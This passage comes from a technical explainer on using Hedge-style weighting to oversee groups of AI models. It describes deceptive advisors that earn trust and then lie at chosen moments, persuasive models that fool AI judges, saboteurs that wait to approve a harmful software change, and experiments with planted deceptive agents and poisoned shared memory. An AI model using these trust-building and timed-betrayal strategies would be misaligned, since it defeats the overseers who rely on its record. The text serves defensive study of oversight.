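| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

When the system saw all six answers, looking back made little difference, and the baseline did slightly better with 1,000 judgments. When it saw one answer at a time, looking back cut regret by 5% with 1,000 judgments and by 25% with 20,000. The number of answers judged per prompt had a much larger effect. With 20,000 judgments, seeing one answer instead of six raised regret about twentyfold, far more than the factor of √6 in the theory.

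The results above apply to honest models with fixed abilities. The quality of a deceptive model's answers is not a fixed function of the prompt, and LimFullFeed's checks are predictable. It always picks the most informative prompt, which tends to be unusual, so a model could answer unusual prompts well and give bad answers to prompts like those already judged. For a learner facing an adversary, Wei and colleagues cite earlier regret bounds of order T√((ln K)/m) when each check reveals every model's loss and T√(K (ln K)/m) when it reveals only one model's loss. These bounds need no assumptions about the models, but they use the weaker comparator, the best single model.

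### Late losses

A bad software change may take months to cause trouble. Suppose every loss arrives 99 rounds late, so the learner sees the loss of decision 1 only after decision 100. It can run 100 separate copies of Hedge in rotation, with the first copy handling decisions 1, 101, 201 and so on. Each copy receives the loss from its previous turn before its next turn, so it has ordinary full feedback on its 100 decisions and a regret of at most √(100 × ln 8 / 2), or about 10.2. Their total regret is at most 1,020, ten times the bound without delay.

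In general, a delay of D rounds multiplies the bound by √(D + 1), and no learner can avoid this factor. If the delay is 99 rounds, and the losses stay the same for 100 rounds at a time and then change at random, the learner gets no useful information about a block until the block is over. In the coin-tossing example, it effectively faces 100 decisions, each with 100 times the stakes, which raises the unavoidable regret from about 71 to about 710.

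Because of the delay, a model that turns harmful also keeps its influence undiminished for 100 rounds before its first loss arrives. If a loss arrives after the team has stopped looking, the learner wrongly records it as zero.

### A judge that makes mistakes

Suppose the learner sees losses reported by a judge. Let C be a limit on the judge's total error over all rounds, both on any one advisor and on the learner's own actions. The learner's true total loss is at most C more than its reported loss. The best advisor's reported loss is at most C more than its true loss. Hedge keeps the learner's reported loss within 102 of every advisor's reported loss, so

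true regret ≤ 102 + 2C

A judge that completely reverses its verdict on 1% of decisions could have C = 100 and raise the bound to 302. At 5%, the bound is 1,102.

The worst case requires errors that systematically favour the wrong advisor, such as a judge's preference for confident prose that one model happens to write. If the judge is too harsh on every advisor by the same amount, the differences between their losses stay the same, and so do Hedge's weights. Random errors that average out to zero for each advisor do not increase expected regret either.

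If the advisors' true quality is stable, errors in the losses the learner observes add regret of at most order C, the total size of the errors, even over very long periods. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each of N advisors has true losses drawn from a fixed distribution, and that the best advisor beats the next by an average of Δ per round. An adversary then falsifies the reported losses. C here is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest error on any advisor in that round. Hedge with a shrinking learning rate has regret of order (log N)/Δ + C, however many rounds there are, and the learner can run it without knowing Δ or C.

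Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Suppose one of two advisors is always right and the other always wrong, and the judge reports no loss for either in the first C rounds. Any learner then has to guess, and loses about C/2. As with honest losses, the learner should apply each new learning rate to the advisors' total losses. Amir and colleagues show that its regret can reach order C/Δ if it only multiplies the old weights.

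### When each advisor has its own error budget

The 2C result depends on limiting the errors on the learner's own actions. Limiting only the errors on each advisor is not enough, because the learner might always be following the advisor that the judge is currently getting wrong. *Online Learning with Nasty Experts* (Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, 2025) shows how much this can hurt the learner, assuming that one advisor is perfect and that the judge's total error on each advisor is at most C.

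With eight advisors, the worst case has three stages of C rounds each. In the first stage, four advisors are always wrong, but the judge reports that all eight are perfect. In the second, the judge reports those four advisors' losses correctly but hides that two of the other four are now always wrong. In the third, it hides the errors of one of the remaining two. The learner can do no better than guess, so it loses C/2 per stage, or 1.5C in total, although the judge has made no more than C errors on any one advisor. With 1,024 advisors, there are ten stages and the loss is 5C.

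If the learner knows C, it can stay close to this limit by choosing evenly among the advisors whose reported loss is at most C. Its loss is then at most (2C + 1) ln N + 2C, or about 620 for C = 100 and N = 8. Hedge with a fixed learning rate can do much worse, with a loss of order C²/log N, but only if there are at least C advisors. With eight models, the judge's errors across all advisors total at most 8C. Its errors on the learner's actions can't exceed that total, so Hedge's true regret is at most 102 + 9C.

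A learner seldom knows how wrong its judge might be. In *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026) therefore have the learner start with a low guess for C. Whenever the best advisor's reported loss reaches twice the guess, the learner raises the guess to that loss, lowers the learning rate and resets all weights. The loss is of order C log C log N. The resets are worthwhile here because the old weights may rest on false reports. Sima and colleagues prove that Hedge without resets can suffer a loss of order C^β for any β below 1.5, however it adapts its learning rate. In simulations with 16 to 4,096 advisors, the loss grew roughly as C^1.03 with resets and as C^1.44 with a standard smooth rate.

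Sima and colleagues also drop the assumption that some advisor is perfect. If the best advisor's true loss is L*, and the learner knows both C and L*, Hedge's true regret is of order √(C(C + L*) ln N) + C ln N.

### Choosing between a cheap judge and a few good checks

In the simple bound of 102 + 2C, the judge's errors contribute more than the constant term once C passes 51, or about one reversed verdict in 200 decisions. Staying below that error rate is demanding for an AI judge, particularly when the advisors are capable models with an incentive to look good. Wei and colleagues list noise in human and AI judgments as a limitation of their method.

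A team could instead have a trusted person check 500 random decisions, which gives a regret bound of 456. An AI judge that scores every decision gives a better bound only if C is below about 177, meaning that fewer than about 1.8% of its verdicts are reversed. A few trustworthy checks can therefore give a better bound than complete feedback that is slightly corruptible.

The team can also use the human checks to estimate the judge's error rate. If the judge is wrong in 10 of the 500 checked decisions, it has probably made around 200 errors in total, give or take about 60. The team should do this separately for each advisor, because an overall error rate can hide a strong bias towards one of them.

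Without such checks, the learner's records may show no sign of a problem. Suppose two models' losses build up steadily over 10,000 decisions. Model A has a true loss of 500, which the judge reports correctly. Model B has a true loss of 3,000, but it is so persuasive that the judge reports only 200. Hedge soon settles on B. Its reported regret is about 17, well within the guarantee, which applies only to reported losses. Its true regret is about 2,360.

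## How one deceptive advisor can earn trust and spend it

Even when the judge never errs, a deceptive advisor can do damage by giving good advice until the learner relies on it and then giving bad advice. Hedge's guarantee covers this behaviour and so limits the damage. Within that limit, how much damage the advisor can do depends on how strongly the learner reacts to each loss and on which decisions the advisor chooses to spoil.

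### One honest advisor and one liar

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System With a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2021) studies the smallest version of the problem, and Bayraktar and colleagues extended that work. An honest advisor is right with probability μ on each yes-or-no question. A malicious advisor knows every answer and the learner's rule, and tries to maximize the learner's loss. The two start with equal weights, and after each round the learner multiplies the weight of a wrong advisor by a fixed number ε. An ε of 0.5 corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.69.

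Let p be the malicious advisor's share of the total weight. Each round has four possible results:

| Malicious advisor | Honest advisor | Learner's expected loss | Malicious advisor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Right | p | Falls |
| Lies | Wrong | 1 | Stays the same |
| Tells the truth | Right | 0 | Stays the same |
| Tells the truth | Wrong | 1 − p | Rises |

The shares change only when the advisors disagree. The malicious advisor therefore loses no influence by lying if the honest advisor makes the same mistake, and it gains none by telling the truth unless the honest advisor is wrong.

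If the learner ignored the malicious advisor, its average loss would be 1 − μ per round, or 0.10 when the honest advisor is right 90% of the time. The simplest attack is to lie in every round. With ε = 0.5, the liar's share of the weight drops from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and then 1/9 over three rounds in which the honest advisor is right. All its lies add only about 1.3 to the learner's total loss, however many rounds follow.

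Etesami and colleagues proved that no plan the attacker fixes in advance does much more harm than naive lying. Over T rounds, the learner's loss under the best such plan is at most (1 − μ)T plus a term of order √(T ln T), so the loss per round still tends to 1 − μ. The attacker's share of the weight after many rounds depends on how often the honest advisor happened to err, and an attacker with a fixed plan cannot adjust its lies to that share. The result seems more reassuring than Etesami and colleagues took it to be, since the learner would lose almost the same amount with the honest advisor alone. They took it as a sign that the weighting rule is not very robust, because a naive liar does nearly as much harm as a sophisticated one.

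In this model, what the attacker can achieve depends heavily on how much it knows about the answers. An attacker that knows nothing about them can do no better than toss a coin in every round. One that knows only some of them can lie in those rounds and copy the honest advisor in the others, since copying doesn't reduce its influence.

### Lying just after the honest advisor errs

An attacker that adapts to events can do more damage. Bayraktar and colleagues describe a strategy that uses only two values of the attacker's share. With μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, it works as follows:

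- When its share is 1/2, the malicious advisor lies. With probability 0.9 the honest advisor is right, the learner loses 1/2 in expectation, and the share falls to 1/3. Otherwise both advisors are wrong, the learner loses 1, and the share stays at 1/2. The expected loss is 0.55.
- When its share is 1/3, the malicious advisor tells the truth. With probability 0.9 both advisors are right and nothing changes. Otherwise the honest advisor errs alone, the learner loses 2/3 in expectation, and the share returns to 1/2. The expected loss is about 0.067.

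In the long run the share is 1/2 in 10% of rounds and 1/3 in the other 90%. The average loss is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.067, or 0.115 per round. Over 10,000 rounds the learner loses about 1,150 instead of 1,000.

The malicious advisor lies in one round out of ten, the same rate at which the honest advisor errs, so nobody could tell them apart by their error totals. The attack works because the malicious advisor lies just after the honest advisor has erred alone and the learner has moved weight to the malicious one.

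The extra 0.015 per round can also be calculated from the attacker's net gain over a full cycle. The attacker gains 1/2 when a lie lowers its share and gives up 1/3 when it earns the share back, because its truthful answer then spares the learner a third of the loss from the honest advisor's error. The net gain is 1/6 per cycle, and a cycle lasts about 11 rounds on average. Letting the share fall further before rebuilding it doesn't help. A cycle from 1/2 down to 1/5 and back yields 0.3 but takes twice as long, so it adds only 0.0135 per round. The same calculation for other cycles shows that 0.115 is the highest loss rate the attacker can sustain with these settings. Bayraktar and colleagues proved a general upper limit of 1 − μ², which is 0.19 here. It holds for every ε but is loose for a moderate penalty like this one.

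Etesami and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find the attacker's best adaptive plan for a fixed number of rounds. There are few cases to examine because the attacker's share of the weight depends only on the difference between the two advisors' penalty counts. The researchers also simulated four honest advisors and one attacker. When every honest advisor was right half the time, the learner's loss was close to that in a two-advisor model where the attacker started with a fifth of the weight. The losses matched less closely when the honest advisors' accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

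### Why a small learning rate defeats this attack

This learner loses an extra 0.015 in every round, forever, so it is not a no-regret learner. This is consistent with the Hedge theorem because the learning rate is fixed at a very high value. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) explains that a learner that multiplies a wrong advisor's weight by 1 − δ makes at most (1 + δ) times the best advisor's mistakes, plus a term of order (ln N)/δ. With δ = 0.5 and a best advisor that errs 1,000 times, the bound is roughly 1,500 mistakes, and the learner makes 1,150 under this attack.

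The attack works because one lie lowers the attacker's share from 1/2 to 1/3. With the best constant learning rate for two advisors and 10,000 rounds, which is about 0.024, one lie lowers the share only from 0.5 to 0.494. The same attack then adds about 5 to the learner's loss over those rounds, compared with 150 before.

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that the loss per round also returns to 1 − μ if the learner uses the shrinking rate described earlier, which for two advisors is √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t. Their proof applies the standard theorem, by which the learner's regret against the honest advisor is at most 118 after 10,000 rounds, whatever the malicious advisor does. The honest advisor's expected loss is 1,000, so the learner's is at most 1,118, or 0.112 per round. After a million rounds the limit is 0.101 per round. The attacker can always hold the loss per round at 1 − μ by lying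 every time, so the upper and lower limits meet as the number of rounds grows.

The paper's version of this rule has a flaw that an attacker can exploit. It only multiplies the old weights, but the textbook theorem the paper cites requires the learner to recalculate them from total losses. Suppose the malicious advisor tells the truth for the first 8,100 of 10,000 rounds and lies in the last 1,900. The honest advisor makes about 810 errors in the first 8,100 rounds, which gives the liar such a large lead that the learner trusts it almost to the end and loses more than 1,800. A learner that recalculates from totals abandons the liar after about 900 lies and keeps its loss within the limit of 1,118.

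### Points earned on trivial decisions

Even the correct rule lets the liar in that example mislead the learner about 900 times in a row. The learner's total loss is still close to the honest advisor's, because the liar's earlier good advice helped the learner avoid most of the honest advisor's errors. The errors avoided earlier make up for the later ones only if all decisions matter equally.

Christiano described the problem in his essay on Arbital. Suppose a predictor is guaranteed to do at least as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out, and is also far better than people at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. Each success on the trivial detail earns it a "point", which it can use to offset a completely wrong prediction when people consult it about something important. If it can earn more points than there are important decisions, it can get all of them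 wrong and still satisfy the guarantee.

Suppose one of the eight models in the running example is right on 200 trivial decisions that the other seven all get wrong. With η = 0.041, its weight is then about 3,500 times that of each rival, and the learner follows it 99.8% of the time. The model then starts to give wrong advice on important decisions while the others give good advice. It has to be wrong 200 times before its weight is level with theirs. If there are only 100 important decisions, the learner gets about 97 of them wrong on average.

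If the model uses up its whole lead, the learner's expected loss over the 400 rounds is about 201, with 51 from the trivial decisions and 150 from the important ones. Every advisor's total loss is 200, so the learner's regret is less than 1, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 102.

Christiano considered this "a very unnatural behavior" for a predictor and thought that nobody should have to defend against it. It would be a natural strategy for a model that intends sabotage, but the model would have to recognise which decisions are important and be better than its rivals at something. It extends its lead only when its best rival errs. If that rival errs on 2% of decisions, even a flawless model needs 10,000 rounds to build a lead of 200. A committee of strong models is therefore harder to exploit in this way than one with a single strong model and seven weak ones.

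### What the remedies cost

Suppose a team can tell in advance that 100 of its 10,000 decisions are important. It can then weight losses by their stakes, for example by counting an important loss in full and a trivial one at a hundredth. The 200 trivial successes now give the advisor a lead of 2, which two important mistakes would erase. The proof of the Hedge bound still works if the number of rounds T in the term ηT/8 is replaced by the sum of the squared stakes, about 101. The best learning rate rises to 0.41 and the bound falls to about 10, measured in important decisions. The ordinary bound of 102 would not rule out losing all 100.

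Stake weighting makes the learner rely mostly on 100 decisions, a small part of its evidence, so its regret bound is about 10 percentage points per important decision instead of 1 per ordinary decision. A model can also exploit labeling mistakes. If the team labels a decision trivial and it turns out to matter, a model can spoil it and receive only a hundredth of the proper penalty.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of stake weighting to protect teams of AI agents. An agent's trust is its good evidence divided by all the evidence about it. A safe action adds to the good evidence, an unsafe action adds much more to the bad, and both amounts are larger for critical tasks. Suppose a serious violation adds 100 units of bad evidence. An agent with 100 units of good evidence and none against it would see its trust fall from 1 to 0.5, but with 1,000 units of good evidence its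 trust would fall only to 0.91. A long good record can therefore still offset violations, although this takes many more safe actions than it would if safe and unsafe actions counted equally.

Christiano suggested comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as a strategy that uses the predictor but defaults to human judgment on important decisions. A predictor that wastes its points does much worse than this strategy, so guaranteeing low regret against such strategies would rule out the behaviour. But he called the approach "unsatisfying", "to say the least".

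For the eight models, there are 64 corresponding strategies, each of which follows one model on trivial decisions and the same or a different model on important ones. Running Hedge over all 64 gives a regret bound of 144, compared with 102 for the eight models alone. Each strategy's weight is the product of two numbers, one based on the first model's losses on trivial decisions and the other on the second model's losses on important ones. The learner therefore behaves exactly as if it kept two separate records for each model, so success on trivial decisions gives a model no influence over important ones.

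Explicitly keeping two records is better still, because the learner can then choose a learning rate for each. Its regret is at most about 101 on the trivial decisions and 10 on the important ones. A person can be a ninth advisor, but the team must then get that person's judgment on every important decision to score it.

Keeping separate records raises the total regret bound when there are many types of decision, because the learner has to find the best advisor for each type from scratch. With ten types of 1,000 decisions each, the bound is 322, and with a hundred types of 100 it is 1,020. A model can also lie only on particular decisions within a type, and a single lie is enough if nobody can repair the harm. For example, it might review routine software changes perfectly for months and approve a bad one only when that change affects a system it is trying to compromise.

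Another remedy is to let old records fade. In the fixed-share rule, the learner updates the weights as in Hedge, then takes a small fraction of each advisor's weight and divides it equally among the others. This keeps every weight from falling close to zero, so no advisor's lead can grow without limit. Suppose the fraction is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.28, values suited to competing with strategies that change advisor ten times in 10,000 rounds. A model with a perfect record then loses its majority of the weight after about 18 consecutive mistakes that its rivals avoid, whether the record covers 200 rounds or 5,000.

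The learner gives up some accuracy for this protection. Its regret bound is about 397 instead of 102 against the best single advisor, and about 709 against the best strategy with ten changes of advisor. Fixed share discounts an honest model's good record as quickly as a deceptive model's, so an excellent advisor can lose its influence after a run of bad luck. A deceptive advisor that has lost the learner's trust can also regain it sooner and so betray the learner more often, although fixed share limits the damage each time.

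### Advisors that want influence

A model whose only goal is a high weight has no incentive to spoil important decisions. As described earlier, it may still misreport its beliefs if the learner scores it by the absolute difference between its report and the outcome.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers calculated how much removing this incentive increases the learner's worst-case loss when that loss is the plain distance. The learner can still measure its own loss this way but update the advisors' weights with a different score, one that honest reports maximize. For learners that do not randomize, the table compares the worst-case losses as multiples of the best advisor's true loss, ignoring terms that become negligible over many rounds. The last column shows the resulting losses when the best advisor's true loss is 500.

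| Advisors and rule | Learner's worst case | If the best advisor loses 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advisors, standard rule | 2 times | 1,000 |
| Selfish advisors, standard rule | At least 4 times | At least 2,000 |
| Selfish advisors, honesty-rewarding rule | At most 3.41 times | At most 1,707 |

A randomised version of the honesty-rewarding rule loses at most 2.62 times as much as the best advisor. When advisors are honest without being rewarded for it, the ratio of a randomised learner's loss to the best advisor's tends to 1. In the paper's simulations, the rules that reward honesty had substantially lower regret than the standard ones.

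A learner that uses squared distance for everything avoids most of this problem, but advisors still have a subtler incentive to misreport. The learner follows advisors in proportion to their shares of the total weight, and an advisor's share also depends on how the outcome changes its rivals' weights. Freeman and colleagues' rule deals with this by treating each share as a bet. It multiplies an advisor's share by 1 + η × (the advisor's score minus the weighted average score). The shares always add up to 1, and an advisor maximizes its expected share in the next round by reporting honestly. The regret is still of order √(T ln N).

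Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, apply the betting idea to language models. Each model submits a prediction and a stake, and the system averages the predictions with the stakes as weights. A model that stakes w receives

w × (its score − a baseline from the other models' reports − c × w)

where c is a positive constant. Because the baseline does not depend on the model's own prediction, the model does best by predicting honestly, whatever the others report. Its best stake is its expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2c, so a model that expects to do worse than the others stakes nothing. Under the older mechanism behind Freeman and colleagues' rule, a model does best to stake either nothing or as much as it can, which says little about how large its advantage is.

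Luo and colleagues tested their system on four question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark, and it predicted about as well as methods that train the weights centrally. Each model learned to use its internal states to decide how much to stake, so it could get more weight on questions in its field. The mechanism's operator may have to pay out more than it takes in, up to a fixed limit.

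All these rules assume that the advisor wants weight or payment. A saboteur could place a large stake on a false prediction and accept the loss. A model that wants influence so it can do harm later has good reason to report honestly until the decision it is waiting for, so until then it would look like an excellent advisor under these rules.

### Experiments with planted deceivers

Researchers have planted deceptive models in groups of language models and measured the damage. None of the systems below uses Hedge, so the results do not test its guarantee, but they suggest how persuasive a single deceiver can be and how well a record of past performance protects against it.

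Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a system of seven models. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model writes the response. In one test, the system answered 805 general questions, and a judge model compared its responses with GPT-4's. In the other, it answered 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages that the final model could not see. The honest advisors knew the correct answer and argued for it. The deceptive advisor, placed in the second group of three, argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, and could invent evidence.

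| Test | Six honest advisors | One of the six deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, wins against GPT-4 | 49.2% | 37.9% |
| Passages, each advisor sees all of the text | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Passages, each advisor sees only part of the text | 92.8% | 44.3% |

On the general questions, the final model won 38.1% of the time without any advisors, so one deceiver cancelled the whole benefit of having them. The worst result came when each advisor had information that the others lacked, although that test also used a different final model. When the final model received nothing from the deceiver, its accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of deceiver, even though it also lost that advisor's part of the passage.

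When four of the six were deceivers and the full text was available, accuracy fell to 29.4%, below the 46.2% the final model achieved by guessing without the passage.

Wolf and colleagues also tried defences that need no record of past answers. The most successful one sorts the advisors' answers into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. It raised accuracy from 44% to 82% in the hardest passage test and restored full performance on the general questions. But it relies on the deceiver being in the minority, and it would discard an honest advisor that was the only one to answer correctly.

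The deceivers in these tests lied on every question without penalty, because the system kept no scores. A learner using Hedge with η = 0.041 would cut such a deceiver's weight to half that of an accurate rival after 17 questions. A deceiver that first builds up a good record matters more for Hedge.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that earns trust before trying to mislead a group. Groups of models discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one attacker insisted on a wrong answer. Using only questions that the group got right without an attacker, the researchers measured how often honest agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. As a defence, they gave all agents ten warm-up questions, set each agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy, and showed these scores to the other agents during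 the discussion. An adaptive attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly, then argued for wrong answers in the discussion.

| Model | No trust scores | Frozen scores, attacker always wrong | Frozen scores, adaptive attacker | Random rechecks, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
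| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Frozen scores worked well against the attacker that was always wrong, but against the adaptive attacker they were much worse than having no scores. For GPT-OSS 120B, attack success rose from 0.09 to 0.95, because the honest agents had instructions to follow the most trusted members of the group. In the last column, the system also checked a random 20% of the later questions and adjusted the scores. This removed most of the damage, but three of the five models were still easier to mislead than they were without trust scores.

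Ten correct answers gave the attacker far more influence here than they would under Hedge, where a ten-round lead produces a weight ratio of only 1.5 at η = 0.041. The attacker was also easy to catch with random rechecks, since it was wrong on every question after the warm-up. Abedini and colleagues note that an attacker targeting only specific decisions would probably require more advanced defences.

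Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of agents that write software, in which some agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared. The tests included five ordinary programming tasks for every attack. DynaTrust stopped more than 86% of attacks, and its success rate was on average 41.7% better than that of an earlier defence, AgentShield. When an agent's trust falls too low, DynaTrust replaces it with a copy that has an empty memory and a clean trust record. This works if someone has corrupted the agent's memory, but if the deception is in the model itself, the copy is just as deceptive as the original and starts with full trust.

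*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a system closer to Hedge. It learns a credibility score for each agent from the agent's past contributions and uses the scores to combine the agents' answers. The paper reports that the system reduced the influence of adversarial agents even when they were in the majority, as one would hope from a rule that weights agents by their records instead of counting votes.

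A record of past success can also mislead a team when the agents read it as text. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a planted agent offered false corrections to a team of models. When it simply stated them, the honest agents rejected them. In one case, an honest agent calculated a net price of $4,210.78 and attributed the planted answer of $4,738.42 to an arithmetic error. When the same correction appeared in the team's shared memory as a lesson from an earlier success, an honest agent again calculated $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42 because the stored lesson seemed to match the task.

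## Why the bound permits rare catastrophes

All the bounds so far assume that the loss from a single decision is at most 1. That is reasonable for a software change that wastes a team's afternoon, but not for one that destroys the only copy of a company's customer records. A catastrophe is a loss that later good decisions cannot repair or average out. Hedge's guarantee still holds when catastrophes are possible, but its bound on regret becomes too large to be useful.

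### Regret grows with the largest loss

Suppose a single decision can cost up to M instead of 1. The learner can divide every loss by M, run Hedge on the results, and multiply the regret by M at the end. The bound becomes

L − L* ≤ M √(T ln N / 2)

which is 102M in the running example. No other rule can remove the factor M, because the coin-tossing example now gives any learner an expected regret of about 71M.

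Let M be the loss from one catastrophe. The theorem then allows the learner about 102 more catastrophes than the best advisor, which is no reassurance to a team that could not survive one. More rounds make this worse, because what matters is the total number of catastrophes. When the number of decisions rises from 10,000 to a million, the bound per decision falls from about 1% of a catastrophe to 0.1%, but the number of extra catastrophes it allows rises from about 102 to 1,020.

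Dividing by M also means the learner barely responds to ordinary mistakes. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000, as much as getting every ordinary decision wrong in the running example. The learning rate for an ordinary loss is then 0.041/10,000. After 10,000 rounds, an advisor that was wrong every time still has 96% of the weight of one that was always right. If the learner instead keeps η at 0.041 without dividing by M, it learns from ordinary mistakes as before, and one catastrophe reduces an advisor's weight to nearly zero, but only after the catastrophe has happened.

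The bound is much smaller if the learner knows that one advisor is good. If it knows that the best advisor never causes a catastrophe and loses at most 500 on ordinary decisions (5% of the loss from one catastrophe), it can tune its learning rate to lower Freund and Schapire's bound from 102 catastrophes to about 2.5.

### A perfect advisor does not prevent the first catastrophe

Suppose one of the eight models is honest and never recommends a catastrophic action, while the other seven are adversarial. The seven give the same good advice as the honest model in all but three decisive rounds of the 10,000. In the first, four of them recommend a catastrophic action and the other three agree with the honest model. This reveals that the four are adversarial, so the learner drops them. In the second, two of the remaining three adversarial models recommend a catastrophic action, and in the third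 the last one does.

Each time, advisors with identical records split evenly. If a coin toss decides which side is harmful, the learner has a 1/2 chance of choosing that side, whatever rule it uses. The expected number of catastrophes before it identifies the honest model is therefore 1.5.

Brânzei and Peres proved that this is exactly the worst case for the best possible rule. For N advisors, one of them perfect, the expected number of mistakes is

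½ × (j − 1 + N/2^j)

where 2^j is the largest power of two that is not greater than N. Each doubling of the committee adds half a catastrophe. The table compares this rule with the two simpler ones described earlier, each against the attack that hurts it most.

| Advisors, one perfect | Follow the majority of clean records | Follow a random clean record | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
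| 4 | 2 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.72 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.38 | 2 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.74 | 3 |

The majority rule does worst when the advisors split evenly, while following a random advisor with a clean record does worst when the liars lie one at a time. In that case, the chance of following the liar is 1/8 in the first decisive round, 1/7 in the second, and so on up to 1/2 in the seventh, for an expected total of 1.72 mistakes.

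If seven models disagree with one, the learner can follow the seven without raising its worst case above 1.5. If the dissenter is the honest model, the learner suffers one catastrophe and then knows which model to trust.

Hedge with its usual learning rate does far worse. Suppose all seven liars recommend a catastrophe in every round, and the learner counts each catastrophe as a loss of 1. Each one cuts the liars' weights by only 4%, so the learner causes about 51 catastrophes in expectation before it learns to ignore them. This is close to the general bound for a perfect advisor, (ln N)/(1 − exp(−η)), which is about 52 here. The small learning rate protects the learner from an advisor that alternates between truth and lies, but it also makes the learner much too slow to abandon an advisor that has caused a catastrophe.

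These totals assume that the learner can carry on after a catastrophe. If the first one ends the process, the learner has to avoid all of them, and with three even splits its chance of doing so is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Picking one of the eight models at random before the first round and following it throughout would give the same chance, so the records the learner collected did not improve its odds.

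### Advisors with identical records

Better learning from records cannot solve the problem, as a single disagreement shows. Suppose all eight models have identical records after 9,999 decisions. On the last decision, some recommend action X and the rest recommend action Y, and exactly one of these actions is catastrophic. The learner has seen the same things whichever one it is, so it must choose X with the same probability q in either case. Its chance of a catastrophe is q if X is the catastrophic action and 1 − q if Y is, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more.

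The argument holds for a record of any length, because another 10,000 good decisions would not distinguish an honest model from one that is waiting to do harm once.

If k of N advisors with equal records recommend the catastrophic action together, Hedge follows them with probability k/N. With eight models, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5% if one is adversarial, 50% if four are, and 87.5% if seven are. A majority vote would do better if fewer than half were adversarial, but the team would need evidence beyond the records to know whether that is the case.

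A liar with a better record than the other advisors is even more dangerous. If its total loss is 50 lower than that of each of the other seven, Hedge at η = 0.041 follows it 52% of the time, even when it alone recommends a catastrophe.

A single catastrophe on the last decision doesn't violate the theorem, because it adds at most M to the learner's regret and the bound is 102M. To do better, the learner needs something other than the advisors' track records, such as a trusted person to ask or the option of not acting.

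### Christiano's low-stakes condition

The bound is informative if M, the largest possible loss from a single decision, is small compared with the total at stake. A team that can tolerate an extra loss of V over 10,000 decisions needs M to be less than about V/102. For example, if it can tolerate an extra loss of 1,000, no single decision may lose more than about 10.

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. This means, among other things, that no AI system can seize resources or corrupt its own training before its developers have time to retrain it.

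The formal version concerns an AI that produces one output at each of T steps and has three ingredients:

- U_t(y) is the expected utility if the AI gives output y at step t and all later decisions are aligned, meaning that they serve what people want.
- ρ is an upper limit on how much U_t can differ between two outputs at the same step. It plays the same role as M.
- k is the retraining delay. Developers can train the AI on everything up to step t before it has to act at step t + k.

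The goal is to achieve total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's. The product ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it. The situation is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

The permitted loss grows in proportion to the delay k. Ignoring constant factors, the permitted loss over 10,000 decisions is 100ρ if k = 1 and 1,000ρ if k = 10. If k = 100, it is 10,000ρ, the same as if every decision did the maximum damage. The goal is therefore meaningful only if the delay is well below √T. A learner that receives accurate losses late can do better, because its regret bound grows only with the square root of the delay.

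Christiano's argument that training can reach this goal starts by dividing the total shortfall among the individual decisions. Suppose the AI has just acted at step t. U_t already assumes that the next decision will be aligned, so an aligned decision at step t + 1 leaves the expected utility unchanged, and a worse one lowers it. The total shortfall is therefore the sum, over all steps, of

U_t(aligned output) − U_t(actual output)

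This sum has the same form as regret, but U_t also counts a decision's effects on everything that happens later, which ordinary regret leaves out. If a decision gives an AI access to a critical system, U_t counts the resulting damage at that step, even if the damage comes months later.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, has regret of order ρ√T when the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters. If the loss were convex and developers could train on the true U_t, the AI would meet the goal. It might perform badly for a while after its inputs changed, but retraining would correct it, and low stakes would limit the harm in the meantime.

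Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Christiano acknowledged that people can usually prove little of interest about gradient descent on them. He expected a similar bound anyway. If training failed to find the best parameters, the aligned model would also do worse, so he thought the fair comparison was with the best model that training can find. This argument is heuristic, and he said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it. He also noted that developers cannot compute U_t, because some effects appear only years later, so he settled for a model that people expect to do as well as an aligned one.

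Christiano set catastrophes aside to work on the separate problem of how to give an AI a good enough objective when people have time to correct its mistakes. He did not claim that real AI systems are low-stakes.

### A safety case that needs low stakes

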